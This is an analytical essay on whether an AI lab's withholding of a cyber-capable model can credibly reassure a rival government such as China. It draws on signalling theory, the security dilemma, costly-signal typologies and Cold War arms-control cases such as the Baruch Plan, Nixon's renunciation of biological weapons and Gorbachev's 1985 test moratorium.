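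Withholding the model probably brought in less revenue than selling it to the public at Fable 5's price would have, even if, as cynics argue, scarcity raises prices. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing partners were to pay two and a half times what Anthropic later charged the public for Fable 5. To match the revenue from a public release at Fable's price, they would have had to buy 40 per cent as many tokens as the whole public would have bought. About fifty organisations, many of them using free credits, probably bought far fewer.

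The loss was smaller than the lost sales, though. In June Anthropic was unsure it had enough computing capacity even for Fable 5, so it could use chips not serving Mythos to serve its other models.

The prestige of withholding a model is harder to value. Anthropic filed for its stock market listing while Mythos Preview was still restricted, and a small rise in its near-trillion-dollar valuation would have been worth more than nine weeks of sales of almost any product. Nobody can tell how much of the valuation came from having a model the company considered too dangerous to sell, but a lab seeking an advantage could have expected some benefit.

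Any price premium from scarcity did not last. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic did not raise the public price when it released Fable 5.1. By November, Anthropic was charging no more for the restricted model than for the public one.

Giving up sales is evidence against greed, but the rival government is worried about hoarding. It might guess that a lab seeking quick profits would withhold a model with probability 0.3, compared with 0.9 for a cautious lab, which would make withholding good evidence of caution rather than greed. A lab seeking a strategic lead would accept the lost sales to get that lead, and its government could make up some of the loss with contracts. A probability of 0.8 still looks about right for that lab, which is close to the cautious lab's 0.9. The revenue objection is therefore a better answer to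 the Chinese commentators who joked about protection money than to the security officials who fear the model.

Stratechery is sympathetic to the cynics but concludes that Anthropic sincerely believes what it says about safety. It says that each resulting policy is also good for business, and calls this "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". If that is right, a rival cannot learn much about Anthropic's motives from its decisions, because its principles and its interests have so far mostly supported the same choices.

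### Reassuring a rival and threatening it

Reassurance means convincing a rival that one does not intend to harm it. Yoder compares it with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to convince a rival that it will fight unless it gets its way. Threats are generally easier to make believable than reassurances. Anthropic could believably threaten to close the accounts of companies that distil Claude, because closing them is in its interest. It would have much more trouble convincing Beijing that it would never help an attack on Chinese networks.

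Good behaviour is weak evidence of a state's motives partly because power changes over time. A state that expects to grow stronger has reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. American observers had this problem with China in the early 2000s. They knew that even a hostile China would have cooperated with US-led institutions, because cooperation let it keep growing without opposition.

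Chinese officials can now apply the same reasoning to American labs. In its May policy paper, Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, so its restraint today is weak evidence of what Americans would do with such a lead. Growing power makes a state's threats more believable, because a state that is willing to fight now will be even more willing when it is stronger.

Reassurance also tends to harm honest senders. A leader who publicly vows to defend a territory loses face only by backing down, so a leader who means it loses nothing by making the vow. But a state that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others, even if its intentions are good. Honest states hesitate to weaken themselves this way, so they often send weaker signals that dishonest states can copy.

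A cautious lab would face similar risks if it shared its findings with Chinese defenders. Chinese hackers might learn of the flaws, and Washington might punish the lab for helping a rival. In the worked example, even a cautious lab therefore has only a 0.6 probability of sharing.

The American public would also do little to enforce a promise to China. Yoder cites experiments in which people punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all. If Anthropic promised early warnings to Chinese hospitals and then stopped sending them, it would probably lose few American customers, and some members of Congress would welcome the change.

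A rival may also not know which issue an act concerns. Yoder's example is China's push for control of the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, national identity, regional military power or trade routes. Washington has little reason to worry about the first two motives but strong reason to worry about the others. A state with hostile aims has an incentive to say that its actions concern something its rival does not care about. In bargaining, however, states have an incentive to say what they value most, because this gets them more of what they want. Even cheap talk can be informative there, because a state that admits caring less about one issue gives up some chance of winning it.

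This problem is especially awkward for Anthropic, which could sincerely want to keep Mythos from criminals and still want an advantage over China. Its published position comes close to that. A real lab can be both cautious and advantage-seeking, though in the worked example the rival must choose between the two. Even if Beijing became certain that Anthropic feared hackers, it would still not know how Anthropic would treat China.

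### Building trust in steps

Reassurance is still possible. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled it as a two-round game. Trustworthy players prefer to cooperate with a partner who cooperates, and hostile players prefer to exploit one. If little is at stake in the first round, hostile players cooperate too, hoping to win their partner's trust and exploit it in the second, when more is at stake. If too much is at stake in the first round, even trustworthy players are afraid to cooperate. Kydd found that at some stakes between these extremes, only trustworthy players cooperate, however little the players trust each other at the start.

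*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. The experimenters secretly made each player trustworthy or hostile by setting the payments, and told everyone whether the odds that their partner was trustworthy were one in three, one in two or two in three. Players could earn up to a dollar in the second round, and the stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of the second round's to twice as much.

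Cooperation over small stakes was weak evidence of trustworthiness. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, and hostile players made the rest. When it was worth twice as much, trustworthy players made nearly 85 per cent.

The players' starting trust mattered more than Kydd's model predicts. When it was lowest, at one in three, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the first round had medium stakes. The rival government in the worked example starts with about the same level of trust, 0.30.

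Students playing for a dollar may behave differently from security ministers deciding about a cyber weapon. But Yoder and Haynes designed the experiment as an easy test for the theory, in which players knew the rules and the odds and could see their partner's move. Governments have none of these advantages and might do worse.

Withholding a model is weaker evidence of motive than even small-stakes cooperation. In Kydd's game, a player who cooperates gives the partner a chance to take advantage, but a lab that withholds a model gives its rival no such chance.

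### Planning for the worst

A rival government could believe a lab's explanation and still have reason to act against it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that much of what a state does to protect itself leaves other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies, whatever Britain intended.

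Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder when a rival could tell defensive postures from offensive ones. This is very hard with models like Mythos, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. Until a repair is public and installed, Glasswing members' work can make China less secure even if every member wants only to protect itself.

A rival's response also depends on how much it would lose by being wrong. Suppose it would lose 100 if the lab was hoarding its model and it had not prepared, and that it could prevent this loss by spending 10 on better defences and a model of its own. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of hoarding is above 0.10. After the lab has withheld its model and shared its findings, the government in the worked example still thinks there is a 0.15 chance that the lab is advantage-seeking. Its expected loss without preparing is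 15, so it spends the 10. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show how a government can be largely convinced of a lab's good faith and still prepare for the opposite.

Offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars, go further and say that states must always treat each other as hostile because they cannot know each other's intentions. Yoder and Haynes reject this because a rational government cannot ignore good evidence. The calculation above takes such evidence into account, since the government would save its money if the lab did something that raised the belief above 0.90.

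The more vulnerable a government is, the less time it has to wait before reacting to a possible threat. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had revealed itself, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, had to react to every disturbance. A country is in something like Austria's position if its banks and power companies run software full of flaws that others can find first.

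Even a well-founded belief about today's motives can go out of date, because leaders, as Jervis writes, "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". A rival's preparations for that possibility can look threatening too. A Chinese model built to protect Chinese networks would alarm Washington for the same reason that Mythos alarmed Beijing.

### Judging a lab one already dislikes

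Distrust can affect the calculation in two ways. First, a government may start with a low opinion of the lab. The table repeats the worked example with three starting beliefs and all the other numbers unchanged.

| Belief at the start that the lab is cautious | After it withholds the model | After it also shares its findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

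In every row, a government's view of the lab's motive changes little when the lab withholds the model. It changes a lot when the lab shares its findings, even if the government began almost certain of the lab's bad faith, though that government still thinks bad faith more likely than not.

A government may also decide that a lab it dislikes would do the same things whatever its motive. The Fudan analysts came close to this when they counted caution as marketing whether it was profitable or costly. If an observer thinks a cautious lab and an advantage-seeking lab are equally likely to share their findings, neither sharing nor any other act judged the same way can change the observer's mind about the lab's motive. More evidence can improve a low starting opinion of a lab, but it cannot help when the observer expects the same acts from both kinds of lab.

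Spence's model could explain why a disliked lab might face a higher standard. He distinguished signals, which a person can change, from indices, which a person cannot, taking both terms from earlier work by Jervis. Spence showed that an employer could require 1.1 units of study from men and 1.9 from women with the same abilities. Experience would never contradict the employer's beliefs, because in each group only the able would bother to study. Anthropic's American nationality works as an index in Beijing. Chinese officials might demand much more proof of caution from an American lab than from a Chinese one, and never see anything that made them reconsider.

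Jervis argues that governments that expect hostility also react faster and more strongly to ambiguous acts. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did, and in the early years it moved more quickly to counter German assertiveness.

A party often makes matters worse by assuming that others know its intentions. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any country that felt threatened by it was showing a guilty conscience. Senator Tom Connally then compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. But Soviet leaders could have feared the alliance without planning to attack anyone. Managers at an AI lab who know they withheld a model out of fear may be tempted to make the same mistake and treat Chinese objections as a sign of bad intentions.

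Jervis also warned against reading a rival too charitably. British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of what they thought had caused the previous war, tended to believe that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate, and they tried to address them. A government that always attributes a rival's behaviour to fear will sometimes be wrong, and may find out too late to do much about it.

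## Which costs could make restraint believable

A rival government that cannot infer a lab's motive from its ordinary decisions can look for decisions that cost the lab something. Cost alone proves little, though, since a lab hoarding Mythos Preview would have given up the same sales as Anthropic did. Political scientists distinguish four kinds of cost that a state can incur to make a threat or promise believable, and Beijing would learn more about a lab from some of them than from lost sales.

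### Four kinds of cost

The political scientist James Fearon described two such costs in 1997. A state sinks costs when it spends something it cannot recover, whatever it does next. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, often by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ both in when the state bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later conduct. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost, of which Fearon had named two.

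Quek called the others installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs are those a state will have to pay in the future whatever it does. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost, and the yearly expense of guarding and running the base is an installment cost. Quek estimates the running costs at about $260 million a year for one base in Europe.

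A state incurs a reducible cost up front but can recover some of it by following through on what it said. Bomb shelters, for example, benefit a government only if it fights, by making the war less costly, so building them makes its threat to fight more believable. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek notes that this was one of the last reports Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a settlement.

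To reassure a rival, a state or lab needs the reverse, a cost that it recovers by leaving the rival alone. The table lists one step of each kind that a lab withholding a model could take.

| Kind of cost | When the lab pays | Does payment depend on later conduct? | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | Promise publicly to report every flaw the model finds to the software's maintainers within 90 days |
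| Sunk | Now | No | Give a single sum to repair open-source software that both countries use |
| Installment | Later | No | Sign a ten-year contract to pay the people who do the repairs |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | Leave a deposit with a neutral body, which keeps it if the lab uses the model against the rival |

Anthropic has already taken on something like two of these costs. The hashes it published for unrepaired flaws would make it easier to catch the company breaking its reporting promise. Its $4 million for open-source security organisations is a sunk cost, though a tiny one for a company its size.

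### Which costs people find convincing

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017 and randomly assigned to one of four experiments. Everyone read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each experiment attached a different kind of cost to the threat, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. In the reducible version, for example, X had already paid and would get the full amount back if it carried out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to follow through, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

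| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

In three of the four experiments, a small cost did not make a threat more believable. Threats with a sunk, tied-hands or installment cost of 2 scored slightly lower on average than free ones, though the difference could be chance. Fearon had suspected that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve. High sunk and tied-hands costs did make the threat more believable, but even an installment cost of 10 made no statistically significant difference compared with none. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable with each increase.

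The experiments support only limited conclusions. All four threats in the first column were free, so they should have scored about the same, but their averages run from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the question seems to have affected scores more than a high cost did in three of the experiments. Quek also deliberately left out everything a real government knows about its rival, and tested threats of war rather than promises of restraint. The results still give a lab some reason to doubt that a modest gift would convince anyone.

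### The Claude that Anthropic held back

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four costs to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most of their examples concerned governments. A state could tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models, or take on installment costs by tracking the chips in its data centres. But one of their three case studies was about companies and contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI.

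Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back until another company was selling a comparable product. Imbrie and colleagues thought this showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off, as The Decoder quotes them in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. They thought Anthropic was trying to encourage responsible habits across the industry, not to win the money back later through a larger market share.

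They judged OpenAI's signal less successful. Safety researchers liked the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, but ChatGPT, released four months earlier as a "research preview", had made a much stronger impression on everyone else. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026. It published 244 pages of test results for Mythos Preview, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, but on the same day it wrote of the need for an American lead.

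Toner was then on OpenAI's board. Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in the New York Times that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded her. He called the paper dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the data OpenAI had used. Toner defended it as an academic study of how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI. Senior OpenAI leaders, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, discussed removing her from the board.

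Sutskever then sided with Toner and two other directors, and in November 2023 they dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out. Altman reportedly described his approach as "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. The paper was only one cause, since the board had been arguing with Altman for more than a year, and Toner has said that the directors were already seriously considering dismissing him.

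The case for reading Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a costly signal has become stronger in one respect since 2023. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that the delay had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. That was a large sacrifice, but Anthropic could not have known its size in 2022, when OpenAI itself regarded ChatGPT as a minor release, so the loss is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than one it had expected.

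The delay was also a weak kind of installment cost. Quek distinguishes installments the sender cannot escape, as with a base too expensive to dismantle, from those it can end at will. Anthropic could end the delay at any time, and did so when it launched Claude in March 2023. The delay does not appear to have slowed the industry much either. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the rivalry between the two companies helped bring on the generative AI boom sooner.

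Anthropic's decision to withhold its chatbot does not seem to have been aimed at any foreign government. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said Anthropic feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. The other parties he mentioned were a couple of companies that could also see how powerful the models were. Imbrie and colleagues likewise described the decision as a message to the industry, though they wrote for policymakers and argued that policymakers could learn from such signals. Few officials anywhere could have been watching a chatbot that the public had not heard of.

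A foreign government that is watching may still not agree that the lab has given anything up. CSET warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments and from companies in other countries. By July 2026 some Americans saw no sacrifice in Anthropic's handling of Mythos either. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), a technology insider called the company's warnings hype that would help it corner the market.

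### Promises about a more powerful future

Chinese officials have less reason to worry about what American labs do now than about what those labs, or Washington, would do with a much larger lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider this problem for states. They imagine that the United States develops AI powerful enough for the country to get its way against any rival indefinitely, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared it might go to war to prevent it. They therefore ask how Washington could convince others that it would not threaten their survival even if it could.

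One obstacle to making restraint believable is the power shift problem, which is that a promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A $10 billion fine would hurt a company today but might be trivial to one whose AI had transformed the economy.

The type shift problem is that a state's motives can change. Signalling models usually assume that a sender's type stays fixed, but governments replace their leaders, and the prospect of great power may change current leaders. Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival can tolerate. Suppose the rival would lose 20 from war now and 100 from submission later. If the chance that a well-meaning state turns aggressive is above 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2, the rival does better to fight now, even if it is certain that the state means well today.

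Public promises do little to solve the power shift problem. Yoder's evidence on broken assurances suggests that voters may not hold a government to its promises, and other states can do little to punish a country that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment which found that fear of a damaged reputation can make assurances credible. They expect some of that fear to survive the shift, but do not think it would be enough on its own.

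Sunk costs are less effective at making restraint believable. In Spence's job-market model, education separates workers because it is easier for the able ones. When a state tries to reassure a rival, an aggressive state has more to gain from being believed, because it avoids a war and can then exploit its advantage. It will therefore bear any sunk cost that a restrained state would bear, and usually a larger one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state bears them whether or not it keeps its word.

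### A deposit, in numbers

The same reasoning applies to labs. Suppose being believed is worth 8 to a cautious lab, because the rival government drops its plans for sanctions, and 15 to an advantage-seeking lab, which could then use its model against a rival that had stopped guarding against it.

If a lab can win the rival's trust by spending 10 on something it can't recover, the cautious lab refuses, because it would end up with 8 − 10 = −2. The advantage-seeking lab pays and comes out 5 ahead, so a rival that trusted whichever lab paid would trust the wrong one. At a cost of 6, both labs pay and the rival can't tell them apart.

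Now suppose the lab deposits 20 with a neutral body, which returns it unless the lab uses its model against the rival. The cautious lab never intended to do that, so it gets its 20 back and keeps the full 8. The advantage-seeking lab would gain 15 from an attack but lose the 20, so it does not attack.

| What the lab must do to be believed | Cautious lab's result | Advantage-seeking lab's result |
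|---|---|---|
| Spend 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Spend 10 | −2, so it refuses | 5 |
| Deposit 20, when an attack is worth 15 | 8 | −5 if it attacks, so it does not |
| Deposit 20, when an attack is worth 100 | 8 | 80 if it attacks |

Unlike a signal such as Spence's, the deposit might not show the rival which kind of lab it is dealing with, because an advantage-seeking lab might also hand over the 20, refrain from attacking and get its money back. But the rival could tell that neither kind had reason to attack. In Patell and Guest's model, too, both types of state normally make the deposit and neither exploits its advantage. The exception is an aggressive state that would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. It refuses to make a large enough deposit, and the refusal reveals its motive.

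The last row of the table shows the power shift problem. If better models raise the gain from an attack to 100, a lab that attacks forfeits its deposit of 20 and is still 80 ahead. Patell and Guest show that a deposit has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise.

Too large a deposit would deter even the cautious lab, because neutral bodies make mistakes. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the body wrongly blames the lab, a deposit of 20 costs the cautious lab 2 on average, which it can afford out of its 8. A deposit of 100 would cost it 10 on average, so it would refuse. A rival would also have a motive to make false accusations if it wanted the money or wanted to embarrass the lab.

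Missed attacks cause the opposite problem. If the body would catch only half of them, the advantage-seeking lab expects to gain 15 and lose 10 by attacking, so the deposit would have to exceed 30 to deter it. Hackers work hard to hide who they are and what tools they used, so even half may be optimistic. How well a deposit works therefore depends on how well the body can check the lab's conduct.

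A sunk cost could still make restraint believable if trust brought the lab something that only a cautious lab wants. A lab that feared a race would value a joint slowdown, but a lab determined to win would not. If being believed led to a slowdown without making the rival lower its guard, it might be worth 12 to the cautious lab and 3 to the other, so only the cautious lab would accept a cost of 10 to be believed. The slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026 does not meet this condition because it comes with chip controls.

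### Who would hold the money

In escrow, a third party holds assets until certain conditions are met. Patell and Guest suggest it for the United States but see three difficulties. The first is deciding when to return the assets, since an aggressive state could wait for its money and attack the next day. The second is setting the amount, since a sum large enough to deter an aggressive state may be too large for any legislature to approve, and a rich enough country would accept the loss. The third is that a state with overwhelming power might take the assets back by force.

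Patell and Guest's best answer to the question of timing is a deposit that the owner can keep using. The United States could place AI chips in a country it does not control and run them remotely. It would lose nothing while it kept its promise, so it would not need to set a return date. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Being able to destroy them quickly would also make theft harder, because an aggressor would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time. For the problem of amount, they suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

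A lab could copy the chip arrangement more easily than a state could, since labs already rent computing power from other companies. For the arrangement to be believable, losing the chips would have to hurt the lab. Labs were short of computing capacity in 2026, so losing a large data centre would do serious damage, but the same shortage would make a lab reluctant to take that risk. Washington might also object to sending advanced chips to a country chosen mainly because America could not control it.

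The return date may be less of a problem for a particular model than for a state. Patell and Guest note that a rival may need reassurance only until it catches up. Within five months, Z.ai's open model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, so a twelve-month deposit would have outlasted most of Anthropic's advantage. But Anthropic would need a new deposit for every model that moved ahead of the others.

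### Removing the option to attack

Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which make an attack impossible or very difficult, so a rival does not have to rely on the sender's calculations. A developer could guarantee that its AI lacks the dangerous ability, or that the AI will refuse to use that ability even when its owner asks.

Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro are a partial example of the first approach. Anyone can test the released model, because its weights are public. But the model kept most of its skill at exploiting flaws, and Moonshot also built a version without the cuts. Removing the ability altogether would hurt defenders, since a model that cannot find flaws cannot help repair them.

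A guarantee that a model will refuse leaves the useful ability in place, but it is harder to trust. Users regularly get around a model's refusals. A more serious problem for a rival government is that a developer with the weights can easily train the refusals away. Anthropic already offers vetted customers a version of its model with some safeguards lifted, so Beijing knows that the public version's refusals do not bind the company.

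Even a sincere developer would have trouble proving its guarantee. A rival would need to know that the models it has heard of are harmless and that there are no others. It would also have to consider whether a harmless model could contribute to research that produces weapons, or help build a successor without the restrictions. Patell and Guest discuss building models that would refuse to help create an unrestricted successor, but warn that this could also make harmful goals permanent.

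They see more promise in narrow restrictions. A weapon that fires only in response to an attack has to determine whether an attack has happened, and both sides would have an incentive to fool it. A weapon that works only inside certain borders needs only to determine its location. A lab could try something similar by running its strongest cyber model only on machines with no connection to outside networks, against copies of software that the customer brings. That would prevent the model from breaking into a Chinese bank directly, but a person could still carry the results out of the room.

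### What changes when the sender is a lab

Patell and Guest write about the American government because it, not a company, would be the one to threaten another country. They also consider companies' models because the government can buy those models, may draw closer to the companies, and may look close to them even if it is not. Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, and Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military scholars who treated DeepMind's achievements as part of American state power.

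Some of their proposals suit a lab quite well. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. A lab could add such a rule without waiting for Congress. It could also promise to announce any change to the rule in advance, so that quietly dropping it would mean breaking two promises. Breaking them would lose the lab staff and customers, so the promises constrain it only as far as those people care about China.

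Labs are also easier to punish than a state with a decisive advantage, because they depend on investors, courts and foreign customers, and no lab will soon be able to do without all of them. If a lab goes public, American investors can also sue it over false statements in its share prospectus. The lab could state there that it has never supplied its model for attacks on foreign civilian systems, although it might not be allowed to discuss classified work.

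The type shift problem is worse for labs. A lab's motives can change with its chief executive or shareholders, and its government can overrule it even if no one at the lab has changed their mind, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. Rosenstock adds that even well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices that their competitors do not adopt.

A lab's deposit also protects a rival only against the lab. If the National Security Agency used Mythos to break into Chinese networks, the American government would benefit and Anthropic would lose the deposit. That risk would give Anthropic a stronger reason to keep its model away from the agency, and the company has refused its government before. But Anthropic's loss of 20 would not deter an agency that expected to gain 100.

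For the deposit to restrain the agency, Washington would have to put up something of its own, or at least publicly endorse the lab's promise. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists pairing government and company signals as a powerful way to show intent. In 2026 those signals differed widely, as President Trump's response to the September calls for a slowdown showed.

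## When unilateral restraint was believed in arms control

During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders several times offered to give up a weapon, or stopped making or testing one, before the other side had agreed to do the same. Archives, memoirs and later testimony now show much of how the rival's leaders interpreted these moves. There is no comparable evidence yet of how Beijing sees Mythos. Moscow rejected an American offer in 1946 and disbelieved an American renunciation in 1969. Washington dismissed a Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1985, but it came to accept that the Soviet troop cuts announced in 1988 were real, and many in the West took them as evidence that Soviet aims had changed.

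### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it said it was willing to give them up. In March an official committee proposed that an international authority control the dangerous parts of the atomic industry worldwide. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, the committee wanted this authority to do advanced research as well as policing, because inspectors who only enforced rules would not recognise new threats. The plan relied more on openness and Soviet cooperation than on immediate punishment.

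The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. It included punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and its order of events favoured the United States. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, the Americans would reduce their arsenal in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control was working. Moscow would have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs.

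Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), cabled home that Gromyko wanted to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing ones. The Soviet Union would have given up nothing, since it had no atomic weapons. The Americans had serious reasons to refuse. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, explains that Washington was bringing its soldiers home quickly, saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe, and would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

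The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes private cables that show how closely Stalin followed the talks. In a speech that October, his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a way to keep the American monopoly and warned that the other side might one day have atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". The United States had done nothing that summer to weaken the charge. Seventeen days after Baruch's speech, it exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. On 1 August, President Truman signed a law that stopped Americans from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain.

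Soviet diplomacy was also partly for show. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, one of the delegation's scientific advisers, wrote to Molotov on 12 October 1946 that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any checking. Just over two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", and in November he approved Molotov's proposal for inspection bodies under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. On 31 December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the threat of a Soviet veto kept the plan from going further.

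The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even if Stalin had believed the American offer. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and had expected Truman to keep his. A more generous American offer might therefore have failed too, but the United States never found out, because it gave up nothing at the start that Stalin would have had to explain away.

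*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode can teach about other technologies, lists seven proposals for international control, including Baruch's. The first was the physicist Niels Bohr's in July 1944. None took effect.

### Nixon gives up germ weapons, 1969

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Over the next few years the army destroyed its stocks. The programme he ended was large. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site in Utah, and reports that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s.

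The United States gave up less than it seemed to when it renounced biological weapons. It still had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while germs spread unpredictably and could harm the army that used them. Biological weapons were also cheap, so if every country had developed them, poorer states would have gained more than America. Nixon was also under heavy criticism at home and abroad for the chemical and biological programme. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, finds it remarkable that neither he nor his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, mentions the decision in his memoirs. They probably would have mentioned it if they had thought it a great sacrifice for peace.

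Moscow nevertheless signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972. The treaty prohibits countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet government greatly expanded its programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

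Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme, and assumed the Americans had hidden it better. Alibek joined in the mid-1970s, so his account is evidence of what scientists told each other, not of what persuaded the leadership earlier in the decade. It is plausible that the leadership thought the same, because a government hiding germ weapons in drug factories knew how easily another country with a large drug industry could do so.

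American intelligence had also encouraged Moscow's disbelief. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the Americans, had passed Moscow false information that the United States still had a clandestine programme. Moscow received similar stories through other channels. One part of the American government was therefore undermining the most credible step another part had taken. A Senate inquiry revealed in 1975 that the CIA had also kept about eleven grams of shellfish poison in breach of Nixon's order, though this was far too little for a war.

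Historians disagree about how much the deception contributed to the Soviet expansion. Garthoff gave it a real share of the blame. Other accounts give more weight to ambition inside the Soviet Union, which had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who helped run the later programme, described in his memoir how Yury Ovchinnikov, a powerful member of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that genetics had military promise. Ovchinnikov wanted money for a backward field and got it through work on the new weapons.

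On that account, the leaders would probably have expanded the programme even if they had trusted Nixon, and disbelief mainly gave them an excuse. The closed Soviet files may hold a better answer. It seems clear that inspectors would have mattered either way. If Moscow really thought the Americans were cheating, inspectors could have shown that they weren't, and if it wanted the weapons regardless, inspectors would have made them much harder to hide.

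### A halt to nuclear tests, 1985

On 29 July 1985, four months after becoming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop underground nuclear testing. The moratorium would run from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year. He invited the United States to join.

The White House answered the same day by inviting Soviet experts to Nevada to measure the size of an American explosion with any instruments they liked (Reagan Library, 1985). Under President Reagan's offer testing would continue, while Gorbachev was offering to stop it.

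A week later a reporter asked Reagan why he would not join. According to the transcript at the Reagan Library, he answered that the Soviets had "just finished their tests" on several new missiles, while the Americans had not yet started theirs. A joint halt would have kept America from catching up. *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the same complaint and added that Gorbachev had picked the Hiroshima anniversary to embarrass the United States. Reagan's objection was reasonable, because a country that has just finished a round of tests loses little by pausing for five months, whatever its intentions.

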